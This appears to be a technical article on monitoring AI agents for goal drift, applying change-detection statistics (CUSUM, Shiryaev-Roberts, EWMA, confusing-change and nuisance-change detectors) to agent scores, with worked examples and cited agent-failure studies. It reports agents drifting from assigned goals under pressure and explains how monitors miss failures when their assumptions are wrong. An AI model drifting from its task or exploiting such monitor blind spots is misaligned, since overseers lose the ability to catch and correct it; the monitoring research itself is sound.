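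With this score, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had the same models continue, for ten steps, an episode in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Most models recovered much better in a second setting, where they had to put emergency-room patients in order. A model that rarely drifts on its own can thus be slow to recover once its context is full of bad examples, which matters when one agent takes over another's work.

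In the version with a change of goal, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. A detector would show these agents returning to the goal if it scored their new purchases, but not if it scored their portfolios.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, formally define drift in a way that allows for temporary returns to correct behaviour. They start from the set of all action sequences that carry out the task faithfully. Drift begins at step d if the agent's actions match one of these sequences before d, but every such sequence differs from the agent's actions at d or some later step. The agent may do several correct steps after d and then go wrong again. But one mismatch is enough, so the definition covers a brief departure as well as a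 persistent one. Applying it also requires the record of what the agent did after d.

Their recovery method makes the simpler assumption that every step after the onset is off task. It works backwards from a suspected onset and stops only after several aligned steps in a row, because one aligned step is weak evidence that it has passed the start of the drift. The method also separates deviations that only read information from those that change something. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, returning to its task ends the deviation but doesn't recover the money.

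### When recovery is no longer possible

A deviation may become persistent long before the episode ends. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed episodes from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on command-line tasks. Half of the episodes contained their decisive error by step 7, half were past recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible evidence of failure by about step 16. If this order is typical, a detector that relies on error messages will often raise its alarm too late.

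Zhao and colleagues judged recovery from what the agent went on to do, so "past recovery" means only that it never did recover. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a stronger test: it lets the agent continue several times from the same point and counts how often it solves the task. Across 60 coding episodes, the point of no return came a median of 19 steps after the decisive step. The episodes had a median length of 100 steps, so this isn't directly comparable with the gap of about five steps in the other study. Still, it suggests that an agent that fails to recover in one continuation might well have recovered in another. In 24 of the 60 episodes, the agent failed without any explicit failure signal after its first edit.

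Lee's results seem to conflict with these early errors. The share of on-path tools did not differ detectably between successful and failed attempts at 10%, 25% or 50% of the episode. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.015 at 75% and 0.039 at the end. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually, not because of a single early mistake. However, the measure uses only the names of tools, so it would miss an early error in how an agent uses them, such as the coding agent's wrong edits.

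### Restarting an agent

If an agent is unlikely to recover, a supervisor can restart it. Lee estimates that restarting the third of attempts with the lowest on-path scores at 75% completion would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this from recorded episodes, without restarting any agents to test it.

The rule can't be used online as it stands. The 75% mark depends on the episode's final length, as did the first-quarter cutoff in the failure predictor. A fixed step number could replace it, but the estimate might no longer hold. Identifying the on-path tools also requires at least three successful attempts at the same task by other model families, which is possible for a task that many agents repeat but not for a new one. The estimate also covers only pairs in which the model both succeeded and failed, and a supervisor can't know in advance which pairs these are.

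The 8.8-point gain may be too high, because Lee assumes that a restarted attempt stays as close to the path as the successful attempts did, and some restarts would fail. Of the 515 pairs, 267 had one success in three attempts and 248 had two, so the average success rate was 763/1,545, or 49%. If restarts succeed at that rate, the gain is closer to 4 or 5 points. It also requires a second attempt, and the supervisor would stop many agents that would have succeeded, since 45% of the flagged attempts did.

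Going back only part of the way could waste less work. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent blocked by errors return to an earlier checkpoint in the same episode and try a different approach. In tests with several models, this raised the success rate on long tasks. For the coding agent, the natural checkpoint would be step 11, just before its first edit to the date code.

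## The cumulative sum method (CUSUM)

To send an agent back to a checkpoint before its mistake, a supervisor needs to know that something went wrong and roughly when it began. CUSUM provides both using one stored number, updated at each step.

### From evidence to a recursion

Write ℓ_i for the log-likelihood ratio of the score at step i. If the change came at step j, the evidence for it by step n is ℓ_j + … + ℓ_n. Nobody knows j, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the most evidence, or zero if they all give a negative total:

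W_n = max(0, largest value of ℓ_j + … + ℓ_n for j = 1, …, n).

There is no need to try every j at every step. All the sums that start before step n include ℓ_n, so the starting point that was best at step n − 1 remains the best of them. If even that sum falls below zero, the earlier steps give no evidence of a change, and the count begins afresh. Hence

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ℓ_n), with W_0 = 0.

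The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives this rule in four ways. Page's own derivation repeats Wald's sequential test, starting a new one each time the previous one ends in favour of the baseline. Another keeps the running total without resets and measures how far it is above its lowest point so far. This distance stays small during normal steps, even when the total has fallen far.

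For a Gaussian score with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and an assumed shift of δ, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(x − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives the usual form,

S = max(0, S + x − k), with k = δ/2,

and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is the allowance, the amount by which a score can exceed the baseline mean without adding to the sum. With k = 0.5, the assumed shift is one standard deviation, and S is the same as W.

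Now take the coding agent's persistent departure, which begins at step 12. Suppose that S is zero after step 7, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and that the scores are as follows:

| Step | Score x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
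| 16 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| 17 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

At step 10 the sum would have been −0.9, so it resets to zero. The alarm comes at step 17, five steps after the change. No score is above 2.1, so a Shewhart chart with its limit at 3 would not have raised an alarm.

The table also shows how the maximum over starting points is found. At step 17, the evidence for a change at step 8 is 4.4, for step 11 it is 5.3, and for step 12 it is 4.9. The best starting point is always the step after the last zero, which serves as an estimate of the change point. Here the estimate is one step early because the score at step 11 happened to be high. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, works through a similar example in which the change comes at the 11th observation and the alarm at the 13th. The last zero is at the 7th, so the estimate is three observations early. Rewinding an agent three steps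 too far would discard only a little good work. The estimate can also be late if the sum returns to zero after the change, and the agent would then restart with the mistake still in its record.

### Choosing the threshold

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both the ARL and the delay for any threshold from one formula, which Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, states as

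mean steps to alarm ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²),

where b = h + 1.166 and Δ is the drift, the average change in the sum per step before any resets. The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum moves in jumps. If the score has mean μ, the drift is μ − k. When the drift is zero, the formula becomes b².

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. Under the baseline the drift is −0.5, and the ARL is

(e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 938 steps.

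After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the drift is +0.5 and the formula gives about 10.3 steps. The formula's results agree closely with a table published by the software company SAS, which uses a more exact numerical method. The last column repeats the calculation for a Shewhart chart with its limit at 3.

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Siegmund's formula | SAS's table | Shewhart chart |
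|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 938 | 931 | 741 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 142 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38 | 161 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM catches the one-standard-deviation shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and has a longer average run length (ARL) between false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for very large shifts. Bourazas points out that the Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, which makes it the right choice for a shift of six standard deviations. People often use both charts together.

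An ARL of 931 steps means a false alarm in about 5% of 50-step episodes. These figures are for a one-sided chart, which detects only increases. Adding a second sum for decreases halves the ARL to 465 steps, so it is worth doing only if a fall in the score would also be a bad sign. Correlation between scores also shortens the ARL. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 200 steps to 38, so a supervisor should adjust the published h using normal episodes.

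### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Page designed CUSUM by intuition, and proofs of its optimality came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that it is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the ARL grows, no other detector with the same ARL can have an appreciably shorter worst-case delay. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that for any required minimum ARL, long or short, a CUSUM that just meets it has the shortest possible delay by Lorden's measure.

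CUSUM is slowest to detect a change when the sum is at zero as the change begins, because a sum already above zero can only bring the alarm forward. The 10.4 steps in the table are counted from a sum of zero, so they already describe the worst case.

The limiting formula for the delay, log(ARL) / D(f1‖f0), comes from dividing the threshold by the sum's average gain per step after the change, which is D(f1‖f0). Before the change, the sum has to climb against its drift to reach the threshold, and the chance of such a climb falls exponentially with its height. The ARL therefore grows exponentially with the threshold, so the threshold grows as log(ARL).

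With an ARL of 931 and a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives a delay of 6.84 / 0.5, or 13.7 steps, about three more than the true figure. The difference is a constant that the formula leaves out, which matters less as the ARL grows. The formula is much better at predicting the extra delay that comes with fewer false alarms. In SAS's table, raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the ARL from 931 to 2,553 steps and adds 2.0 steps of delay, as the formula predicts.

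These strong results assume that the scores are independent, that the detector uses the correct distributions for before and after the change, and that the change is permanent. An agent's record is unlikely to meet these assumptions.

### When the assumed change is wrong

The distribution after the change is the hardest of these to get right. Normal episodes are plentiful, but agents can go wrong in many ways, and each may shift the score by a different amount. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, studied what happens when a detector uses the right baseline f0 but assumes a density g after the change, when the true one is f1. If A is the threshold on the likelihood ratio (e^h in our example), the delay for large A is at most about

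log A / [D(f1‖f0) − D(f1‖g)],

as long as the denominator is positive. In the Gaussian case with an assumed shift of 1 and a true shift of δ, the denominator is δ²/2 − (δ − 1)²/2, or δ − 0.5. This is the drift of the sum with k = 0.5. CUSUM therefore tolerates a wrong assumption if the true distribution is closer to the assumed change than to the baseline. A shift of 0.6 passes this test, and one of 0.4 fails it.

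SAS's figures for k = 0.5 show how much depends on the sign of the drift:

| Threshold h | ARL | Steps to detect a shift of 1 (drift +0.5) | Shift of 0.5 (drift 0) | Shift of 0.25 (drift −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 | 77 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 | 142 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51 | 251 |

With a positive drift, each extra unit of threshold adds two steps. With no drift, the sum wanders and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of increases. With a negative drift, a true alarm arises much as a false one does, through a rare climb against the drift. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Many Steps into One* that the delay grows as the logarithm of the ARL when the drift is positive, as the square of the logarithm when it is zero, and as a power of the ARL when it is negative. For the shift of 0.25, the power is one half, so making false alarms 100 times rarer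 eventually makes the delay ten times longer.

This fault is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in normal episodes. Wu and Yang prove that the ARL is at least A even if the assumed change is wrong, since false alarms depend only on the baseline. A supervisor could test such a detector on thousands of normal episodes and find few false alarms, even though it almost never catches the failures that matter.

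Zhou and colleagues found an example in the memories of AI agents. An agent can save an answer and reuse it, but the answer becomes wrong when the facts change. Some systems decide when to discard a memory by counting its successes and failures. A counter that adds one point for each failure, subtracts one for each success and never falls below zero is a CUSUM, even if its designer didn't intend it to be. Giving equal points amounts to assuming that the memory's failure rate has risen from 5% to 95%. If the rate has risen only to 25%, the count falls by half a point per use on average. A failure should then weigh about seven times as much as a success, because log(0.25/0.05) is about seven times as large as log(0.95/0.75). With these weights, the counter detected the change in 41 uses at an ARL of about 160,000 uses, 5.7 times as fast as with equal points. The same calculation applies to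 any monitor that counts an agent's failed commands.

A wrong baseline has the opposite effect, causing more false alarms. If normal scores average 0.5 instead of 0, the drift is zero before any change, and the ARL falls from 931 steps to 38. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) notes that a positive drift before the change requires a very large threshold to keep the ARL long. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) gives conditions that cover both errors: the true baseline should be closer to the assumed baseline than to the assumed change, and the reverse should hold for the true change.

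*Change Detection Algorithms* suggests choosing k by setting the assumed shift to the smallest plausible one, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The smallest shift worth an alarm seems the safest choice for agents, since a larger shift also gives a positive drift, while a shift smaller than the assumed one may not. This choice has a drawback when there are excursions, as we will see.

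### Variants

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) avoids choosing the shift in advance. It finds the size of shift, as well as the starting point, that best fits the scores. For a Gaussian score with standard deviation 1, the best-fitting shift is the average score since the starting point, and the evidence becomes

largest value of (x_j + … + x_n)² / [2(n − j + 1)] for j = 1, …, n.

For steps 8 to 17 of the coding agent's episode, the GLR is 5.5, reached with a shift of 1.26 starting at step 11. CUSUM, which assumed a shift of 1, gave 5.3. The GLR is never smaller than CUSUM's evidence because it is the maximum over shifts that include 1. This is also true when nothing has changed, so the GLR needs a higher threshold for the same ARL. The related mixture, or weighted, CUSUM averages the likelihood ratio over many possible shifts instead of using only the best one.

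Neither method has a simple recursion in general, because a new score can change which shift fits best, so the detector has to reconsider every starting point at each step. This computation is trivial in a 60-step episode but not for an agent that works for months. Window-limited versions therefore consider only starting points within the last w steps. Xie and colleagues report that these can still be asymptotically optimal if w suits the chosen ARL. A window that is too short will miss small shifts, which need many steps of evidence. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) instead proposes using the window to estimate the size of the shift from recent scores, then using that estimate in CUSUM. This method is also asymptotically optimal and needs a much smaller window than the GLR, but it requires a known baseline and a known minimum distance between the baseline and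 the distribution after the change.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure addresses a different weakness, which is that CUSUM relies on a single best starting point even when several are almost as good. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

R_n = (1 + R_(n−1)) × exp(ℓ_n), with R_0 = 0.

If we start R at step 8 of the coding agent's episode, it reaches about 612 by step 17, while the likelihood ratio for the best single starting point is e^5.3, or 200. When nothing has changed, the expected value of R_n is n. Wu and Yang use this fact to prove their bound on false alarms. R is at least the threshold A when the alarm sounds, so the average number of steps before a false alarm (the ARL) must also be at least A. CUSUM's likelihood ratio is never larger than R, so its ARL is at least as long at the same threshold. The bound is loose. For h = 5, it guarantees CUSUM an ARL of only e^5, or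 148 steps, while the true ARL is 931.

The ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which starts at zero, also comes within a constant of the shortest possible delay by Pollak's measure. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* derives a rule that is almost optimal by this measure, and Xie and colleagues describe that rule as the same procedure with a random starting value. For an agent monitor, the choice between Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM probably matters much less than the choice of score.

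An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) requires no assumption about the distribution after the change. It combines the new score with the previous average,

Z_n = λx_n + (1 − λ)Z_(n−1),

so that older scores count for less and less. A common choice for λ is 0.2. On a normal, independent score, the standard deviation of Z then settles at one third, and an alarm limit three of these above the mean is at Z = 1.

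### What an excursion does to the sum

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, a score two standard deviations above the baseline adds 1.5 to the sum at each step. After three steps the sum is 4.5, which is below the threshold. After four it is 6, and the alarm has sounded. In general, an excursion of size a that lasts d steps sets off an alarm if

(a − k) × d > h.

| Size of excursion (standard deviations) | Added per step | Longest excursion without an alarm |
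|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 or less | any length |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 steps |
| 1.5 | 1 | 5 steps |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 steps |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1 step |
| 6 | 5.5 | none |

Once the score returns to normal, the sum falls by 0.5 per step. It therefore takes nine steps to return to zero after a three-step excursion, and a second excursion during that time adds to what is left. If fewer than eight normal steps separate two such excursions, the second sets off an alarm that neither would have caused alone. Even one-step excursions can accumulate. If the score is two standard deviations high in more than a quarter of steps, the sum rises more than it falls and eventually crosses the threshold. A supervisor might welcome that alarm, since an agent that keeps straying may need help, but it doesn't mean that any single deviation has lasted.

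These limits are inexact because random variation can push the sum past 5. Without the floor at zero, the sum would have a standard deviation of at least 1.7 at the end of the three-step excursion. The chance of an alarm by then is at least 39%, and for the four-step excursion it is at least 69%. CUSUM is still much less sensitive to brief jumps than the Shewhart chart. If its sum is at zero, a one-step jump of four standard deviations sets it off at that step only 7% of the time, against 84% for the Shewhart chart. The leftover sum does make an alarm more likely over the next few steps.

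The choice of k also affects how the detector responds to excursions. The following settings have broadly similar ARLs in SAS's table. The values in the last two columns are calculated without noise.

| k | h | ARL | Steps to detect a lasting shift of 0.5 | Lasting shift of 2 | Longest excursion of size 2 without an alarm | Steps to drain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 737 | 29 | 5.2 | 4 steps | 28 |
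| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 38 | 4.0 | 3 steps | 9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 716 | 68 | 3.3 | 2 steps | 2 |

A small k works best for detecting small lasting shifts, and it also allows a slightly longer excursion without raising an alarm. But the sum then takes 28 steps to return to zero, which could be half of the episode, and later excursions are more likely to add to it. With a large k, the sum returns to zero soon after an excursion, but the detector takes longer to detect a small lasting shift.

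With λ = 0.2 and a limit of 1, three steps at two standard deviations raise the EWMA to 0.98 and a fourth raises it to 1.18, so it tolerates as many such steps as CUSUM does. Once the excursion ends, the EWMA loses a fifth of its value at each step, or about half in three steps, whereas CUSUM would lose only a third of its sum in that time. But without noise, a shift smaller than one standard deviation never takes the EWMA past its limit, however long it lasts, while CUSUM with k = 0.5 eventually detects any shift above 0.5 standard deviations.

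In the coding agent's harmless episode, the scores match those of the persistent departure through step 16, when S is 3.9. If the score returns to about zero at step 17, S gradually falls back to zero and there is no alarm. In the persistent departure, the alarm comes at step 17. CUSUM distinguished the two episodes only because the first five bad steps happened not to bring S up to the threshold. With somewhat higher scores in those steps, it would have raised an alarm in both.

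The parameters k and h set a tolerance for a shift's size times its duration, so an alarm does not show that the change is lasting. A six-standard-deviation error triggers an alarm even if the agent corrects it at the next step, while a lasting shift of 0.4 standard deviations can continue for the whole episode without one. Lasting changes take longer to detect if we raise the tolerance. Tolerating five steps at two standard deviations would require raising h from 5 to 7.5, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation would then take about 15 steps to detect instead of 10. Raising k to 1 and keeping h at 5 would also tolerate those five steps, but the sum would have zero drift under the lasting shift, which would take 38 steps to detect.

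The tolerance needed depends on how long agents take to recover. In the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, the median recovery took two steps, which the usual settings can accommodate for a deviation of this size, but the slowest took 78. Tolerating a 78-step deviation of two standard deviations would require an h of 117, and a lasting change of the same size would then go undetected until its 79th step.

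## Separating a passing excursion from a lasting change

CUSUM's tradeoff between tolerating excursions and catching lasting changes applies to every detector if an excursion and a lasting change produce the same scores while the excursion lasts. The scores then differ only after the excursion ends, so a detector has to wait until most excursions would have ended to tell the two apart.

### A limit on every detector

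Suppose that a deviation began n steps ago and that the scores since then are x_0, …, x_n. Let f1 be the density of the score during either kind of deviation, and let L be the length of an excursion. If the deviation is persistent, the density of the scores is

f1(x_0) × … × f1(x_n).

If it is an excursion, it is still under way with probability P(L > n), and the density is then the same product. Otherwise it has ended, and the most recent scores follow the baseline. The overall density for an excursion is therefore

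P(L > n) × f1(x_0) × … × f1(x_n) + a term for excursions that have ended.

The last term can't be negative, so the scores are at most 1/P(L > n) times as probable under a persistent departure as under an excursion. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the deviation is persistent can then never exceed

(odds at the onset) / P(L > n).

This holds for any scores and any detector. The odds reach the limit if the score correctly shows at every step whether the agent is deviating.

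Suppose we can always tell whether the agent is deviating, and that passing excursions are 20 times as common as lasting changes. Suppose also that an excursion ends with probability 0.2 at each step, so its mean length is five steps. If a deviation is still going after n steps, the odds that it is a lasting change are (1/20) / 0.8^n.

| Steps since onset | Excursions still under way, out of 20 | Odds of persistence | Probability of persistence |
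|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1 to 6.6 | 13% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1 to 2.1 | 32% |
| 14 | 0.88 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.23 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 27 | 0.05 | 21 to 1 | 95% |

The odds pass even at 14 steps and 19 to 1 at 27 steps. The coding agent's persistent departure begins at step 12, so a supervisor could not be 95% sure of it before step 39 of a 60-step episode. If the same departure began at step 40, the episode would end first. (An excursion that is still under way when the episode ends also counts as persistent, which improves the odds late in an episode, but by then there is little left to save.)

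The size of the deviation doesn't appear in this calculation. Each further step adds −log(0.8), or 0.22 units, to the evidence for persistence, whether the score is one standard deviation above the baseline or six. CUSUM's sum grows much faster for the larger deviation, but it measures the evidence that the score has changed, not whether the change will last. If the scores are noisy, the detector must also rule out that the agent has already recovered. The evidence for persistence then eventually grows by 0.22 per step or by D(f1‖f0), whichever is smaller. For a shift of half a standard deviation, D(f1‖f0) is only 0.125, so noise limits the growth to 0.125 per step.

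Since the odds depend only on the time since onset, the best rule for perfectly visible deviations is to raise an alarm once one has lasted a fixed number of steps. An alarm at 14 steps catches every departure that lasts that long, but 4.4% of excursions also trigger it. With excursions 20 times as common as departures, there is almost one needless alarm for every useful one. At 27 steps, there is about one needless alarm for every 21 useful ones. If stopping a departure immediately is worth more than 20 needless interruptions, as it might be for an agent that is deleting files, the supervisor shouldn't wait at all.

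### How long excursions last

The necessary wait depends mainly on how long excursions usually last. With excursions still 20 times as common as departures and a constant chance of ending, it changes as follows:

| Mean length of an excursion | Steps until even odds | Steps until 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 27 |
| 10 | 29 | 57 |
| 20 | 59 | 116 |

Doubling the mean length of an excursion roughly doubles the wait. How common excursions are matters less, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of excursions to departures. With a mean length of five steps, raising that ratio from 20 to 100 lengthens the wait for odds of 19 to 1 from 27 steps to 34. A ratio of 20 may be too high for agents. Duan and colleagues found that agents corrected 55% of their errors on desktop tasks, so the odds of persistence were close to even at the onset. From those odds, reaching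 19 to 1 would take 15 steps.

A constant chance of ending is the more doubtful assumption, since the same study suggests that the chance of recovery falls as an error lasts. Statisticians call a distribution of lengths heavy-tailed if very long excursions are much more common than a constant chance would imply. For example, let

P(L > n) = 1 / (1 + n/4.5)².

The mean excursion length is again about five steps. But the chance that an excursion ends at the next step falls from 33% at first to 8% once it has lasted 20 steps, because the excursions likely to end quickly have mostly ended by then. The odds that the change is lasting rise above even at 16 steps, almost the same as before, but don't reach 19 to 1 until 84 steps.

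A supervisor who wrongly assumed that an excursion has a constant chance of ending at each step would raise the alarm at 27 steps, believing the change was 95% likely to be lasting. The true odds would be 2.45 to 1, or 71%. The supervisor couldn't detect this mistake from the mean length of past excursions, because the mean is the same in both cases. They would need to know what fraction of excursions last beyond 27 steps. With a constant chance of 0.2, only about one in 400 does, so estimating the fraction requires records of thousands of excursions, and short episodes cut off the longest excursions.

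### When the two kinds of deviation look different

The limit no longer applies if the scores differ between excursions and persistent departures. For instance, an agent that is about to recover might try several different commands, while a stuck agent might repeat the same edit. Counting repeated edits would then help distinguish the two cases, even though counting errors doesn't.

If the score has density fE during an excursion and fP during a persistent departure, each step of a departure adds D(fP‖fE) to the evidence on average, as well as the 0.22 from the passing of time. In the example with 20 excursions per departure, reaching odds of 19 to 1 requires log(380), or about 5.9, units of evidence. This takes about 27 steps from the passing of time alone, about 17 if the two mean scores differ by half a standard deviation, and about eight if they differ by a whole one. A new score that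 separates excursions from departures even slightly can therefore save more time than a better detector. Duan and colleagues' predictor did better than chance at telling from the record whether an agent would recover, which suggests that such scores exist.

Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change*, studied how to use such a difference. In their model, the system starts normal and undergoes at most one change, which is either bad or confusing. A confusing change is real but harmless, like the daily rise and fall of traffic on a computer network monitored for attacks. The detector's mean time to alarm should be at least γ both when nothing changes and when the change is confusing.

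Let f0, fC and fB be the densities of normal scores, scores after a confusing change and scores after a bad change. An ordinary CUSUM accumulates log(fB/f0). After a confusing change, this sum grows by

D(fC‖f0) − D(fC‖fB)

per step on average. It therefore rises towards a false alarm if the confusing change is closer to the bad one than to the baseline. The alternative is a CUSUM that accumulates log(fB/fC), but this sum can rise while the system is still normal. The settings that Chen and colleagues used in their simulations show all the possibilities. All the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the baseline mean is 0.

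| Mean after confusing change | Mean after bad change | Growth of the bad-versus-normal sum after a confusing change | Growth of the bad-versus-confusing sum on normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.12 | −0.475 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The bad-versus-normal sum is enough in the top row, and the bad-versus-confusing sum is enough in the middle row. Neither works in the bottom row, where the harmless change is larger than the harmful one. This could easily happen with agents, since running a set of failing tests may produce far more errors than working on the wrong file.

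Running both sums from the start and waiting until both pass their thresholds doesn't solve the problem. In the bottom row, the bad-versus-confusing sum climbs throughout the normal period, so it may be far above its threshold when a confusing change arrives. Chen and colleagues propose two remedies. S-CuSum starts the bad-versus-confusing sum only after the bad-versus-normal sum has passed its threshold. J-CuSum runs both from the start but resets the bad-versus-confusing sum whenever the bad-versus-normal sum falls to zero. Thresholds of log γ are high enough to meet both false-alarm requirements. J-CuSum was faster in all their simulations, although both methods have the same proved upper limit on delay.

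For large γ, no detector that meets these requirements can have a worst-case mean delay appreciably below

log γ / min{D(fB‖f0), D(fB‖fC)}.

In the middle row with γ = 1,000, telling the bad change from normal behaviour requires about 10 steps, but telling it from the confusing change requires about 55, so the bound is about 55. As the two changes become more alike, the bound grows without limit. This agrees with the earlier argument, since a confusing change in this model never ends and waiting can't expose it.

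The assumption that the confusing change lasts can lead to a false alarm when the change is a passing excursion. Both procedures stop updating the bad-versus-normal sum once it passes its threshold. Suppose that, with the means in the bottom row, an excursion carries this sum past the threshold and the agent then recovers. The bad-versus-confusing sum then gains 0.375 per step from normal scores and reaches log(1,000) about 18 steps later, raising an alarm when the agent is working normally again. If the bad-versus-normal sum kept updating, it would fall after the recovery, but only by 0.125 per step, so a long excursion could still cause this false alarm.

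### Harmless and harmful changes in the same episode

An agent may move into a new phase of its task and go wrong later, or go wrong first and then change phase. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, allow for both orders. They call the harmless change a nuisance and the harmful one critical. Their main example is an electric motor, where a change in load is a nuisance and a failing bearing is critical. The model has four distributions:

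| | Before the nuisance change | After the nuisance change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critical change | f | f_n |
| After the critical change | g | g_n |

For the coding agent, f could describe normal scores while it reads files, and f_n could describe normal scores while it runs tests. Then g and g_n would describe its scores in those same two phases after it has gone wrong.

An obvious approach has two stages: detect which change came first, then look for the other. Its weakness is that a mistake in the first stage carries over to the second. Lau and Tay instead compare the best harmful explanation of the recent scores with the best harmless one. For each possible starting step k, they calculate

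log [ max(g throughout, g_n throughout) / max(f up to some step, then f_n) ],

where each entry stands for the probability density of all the scores from step k to now. The harmless explanation can place the switch from f to f_n at whichever step fits best, or leave it out. The detector takes the largest value over all k and raises an alarm when this reaches a threshold b. There is no simple recursion like CUSUM's, so it considers only starting steps within a recent window.

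With threshold b, the ARL is at least e^b/2 wherever the nuisance change falls. Lau and Tay prove that, for large b, the worst-case mean delay is at most about b/I, where I is the smallest divergence of either harmful distribution (g or g_n) from either harmless one (f or f_n). The delay depends on the smallest divergence because the detector has to rule out the harmless distribution that most resembles the harmful one. The window must be longer than b/I, or the evidence can't reach the threshold. Lau and Tay also prove that the delay is asymptotically the shortest possible, provided that g is not too similar to f_n.

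In one of their simulations, the nuisance change raised the mean from 0 to 2 and the critical change raised the variance from 1 to 10. The statistic stayed low for the 500 steps between the two changes, then rose steeply after the critical one. With these values, I = 3.34. An ARL of 1,000 requires b = log(2,000), or 7.6, so the formula gives a delay between two and three steps.

The other main simulation had a smaller critical change, a rise in the mean from 0 to 0.5, and a nuisance change that doubled the variance. The method had a shorter delay than the two-stage approach when the ARL was long. But the smallest divergence is now D(g_n‖f_n), at only 0.0625, so the same threshold gives a worst-case delay of about 122 steps, and an agent's episode would probably end before then.

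Lau and Tay also tested the method on vibration data from real motors, using normal and faulty bearings under two loads. It had the shortest delay of the methods they compared, but only by one to four samples, because the fault was so obvious that every method found it quickly. They learned the four distributions from 12,000 training samples. To use the method on agents, someone would have to collect a similar record of failures in each phase. Its advantage is likely to be greatest for subtle failures, which are also the hardest to label.

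The model assumes that a nuisance change is lasting. Once the scores have moved from f to f_n, they never return to f, and a critical change can only move them to g_n. An excursion breaks this assumption. In the simulation with variances of 1 and 10, suppose the mean rises to 2 for 20 steps and then returns to 0 for 20 steps, with no change in variance. The harmless explanation allows a switch from f to f_n but not back, so it fits only half of these 40 scores well. A variance of 10 fits the 40 scores better overall, by about 0.4 units for each pair of high and low scores. The statistic therefore rises to about 8, above the threshold of 7.6, and the detector raises a false alarm because the agent has recovered. Allowing the harmless explanation to switch back would fix this, but the detector would then have to search over two switching points instead of one, and Lau and Tay's proofs would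 need extending.

### Models of temporary change

Other work studies changes that end, usually called transient changes, but most of it aims to detect them rather than ignore them. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) surveys methods for doing this and lists radar, sonar and medicine among the fields that need them. A radar operator, for example, wants to know about an aircraft even though its signal will soon disappear.

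If the change lasts exactly l steps, the natural statistic is a moving sum, which adds the log-likelihood ratios of the last l scores. A moving sum is useful for agents because an excursion no longer affects it l steps after the excursion ends. After ten steps at two standard deviations, CUSUM with k = 0.5 has a sum of 15, ignoring noise, and takes 30 normal steps to return to zero. A ten-step moving sum is clear of the excursion after only ten. But the moving sum still measures size multiplied by duration, so a large excursion can trigger an alarm as easily as a small lasting change.

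Heydari and Tajer (2018), in *Quickest Search for a Change Point*, model a system with several temporary changes, where the aim is to raise an alarm on the very step at which one of them begins. They prove that a Shewhart chart on the likelihood ratio is optimal for this, which is a good reason not to use one alone when the aim is to ignore temporary changes.

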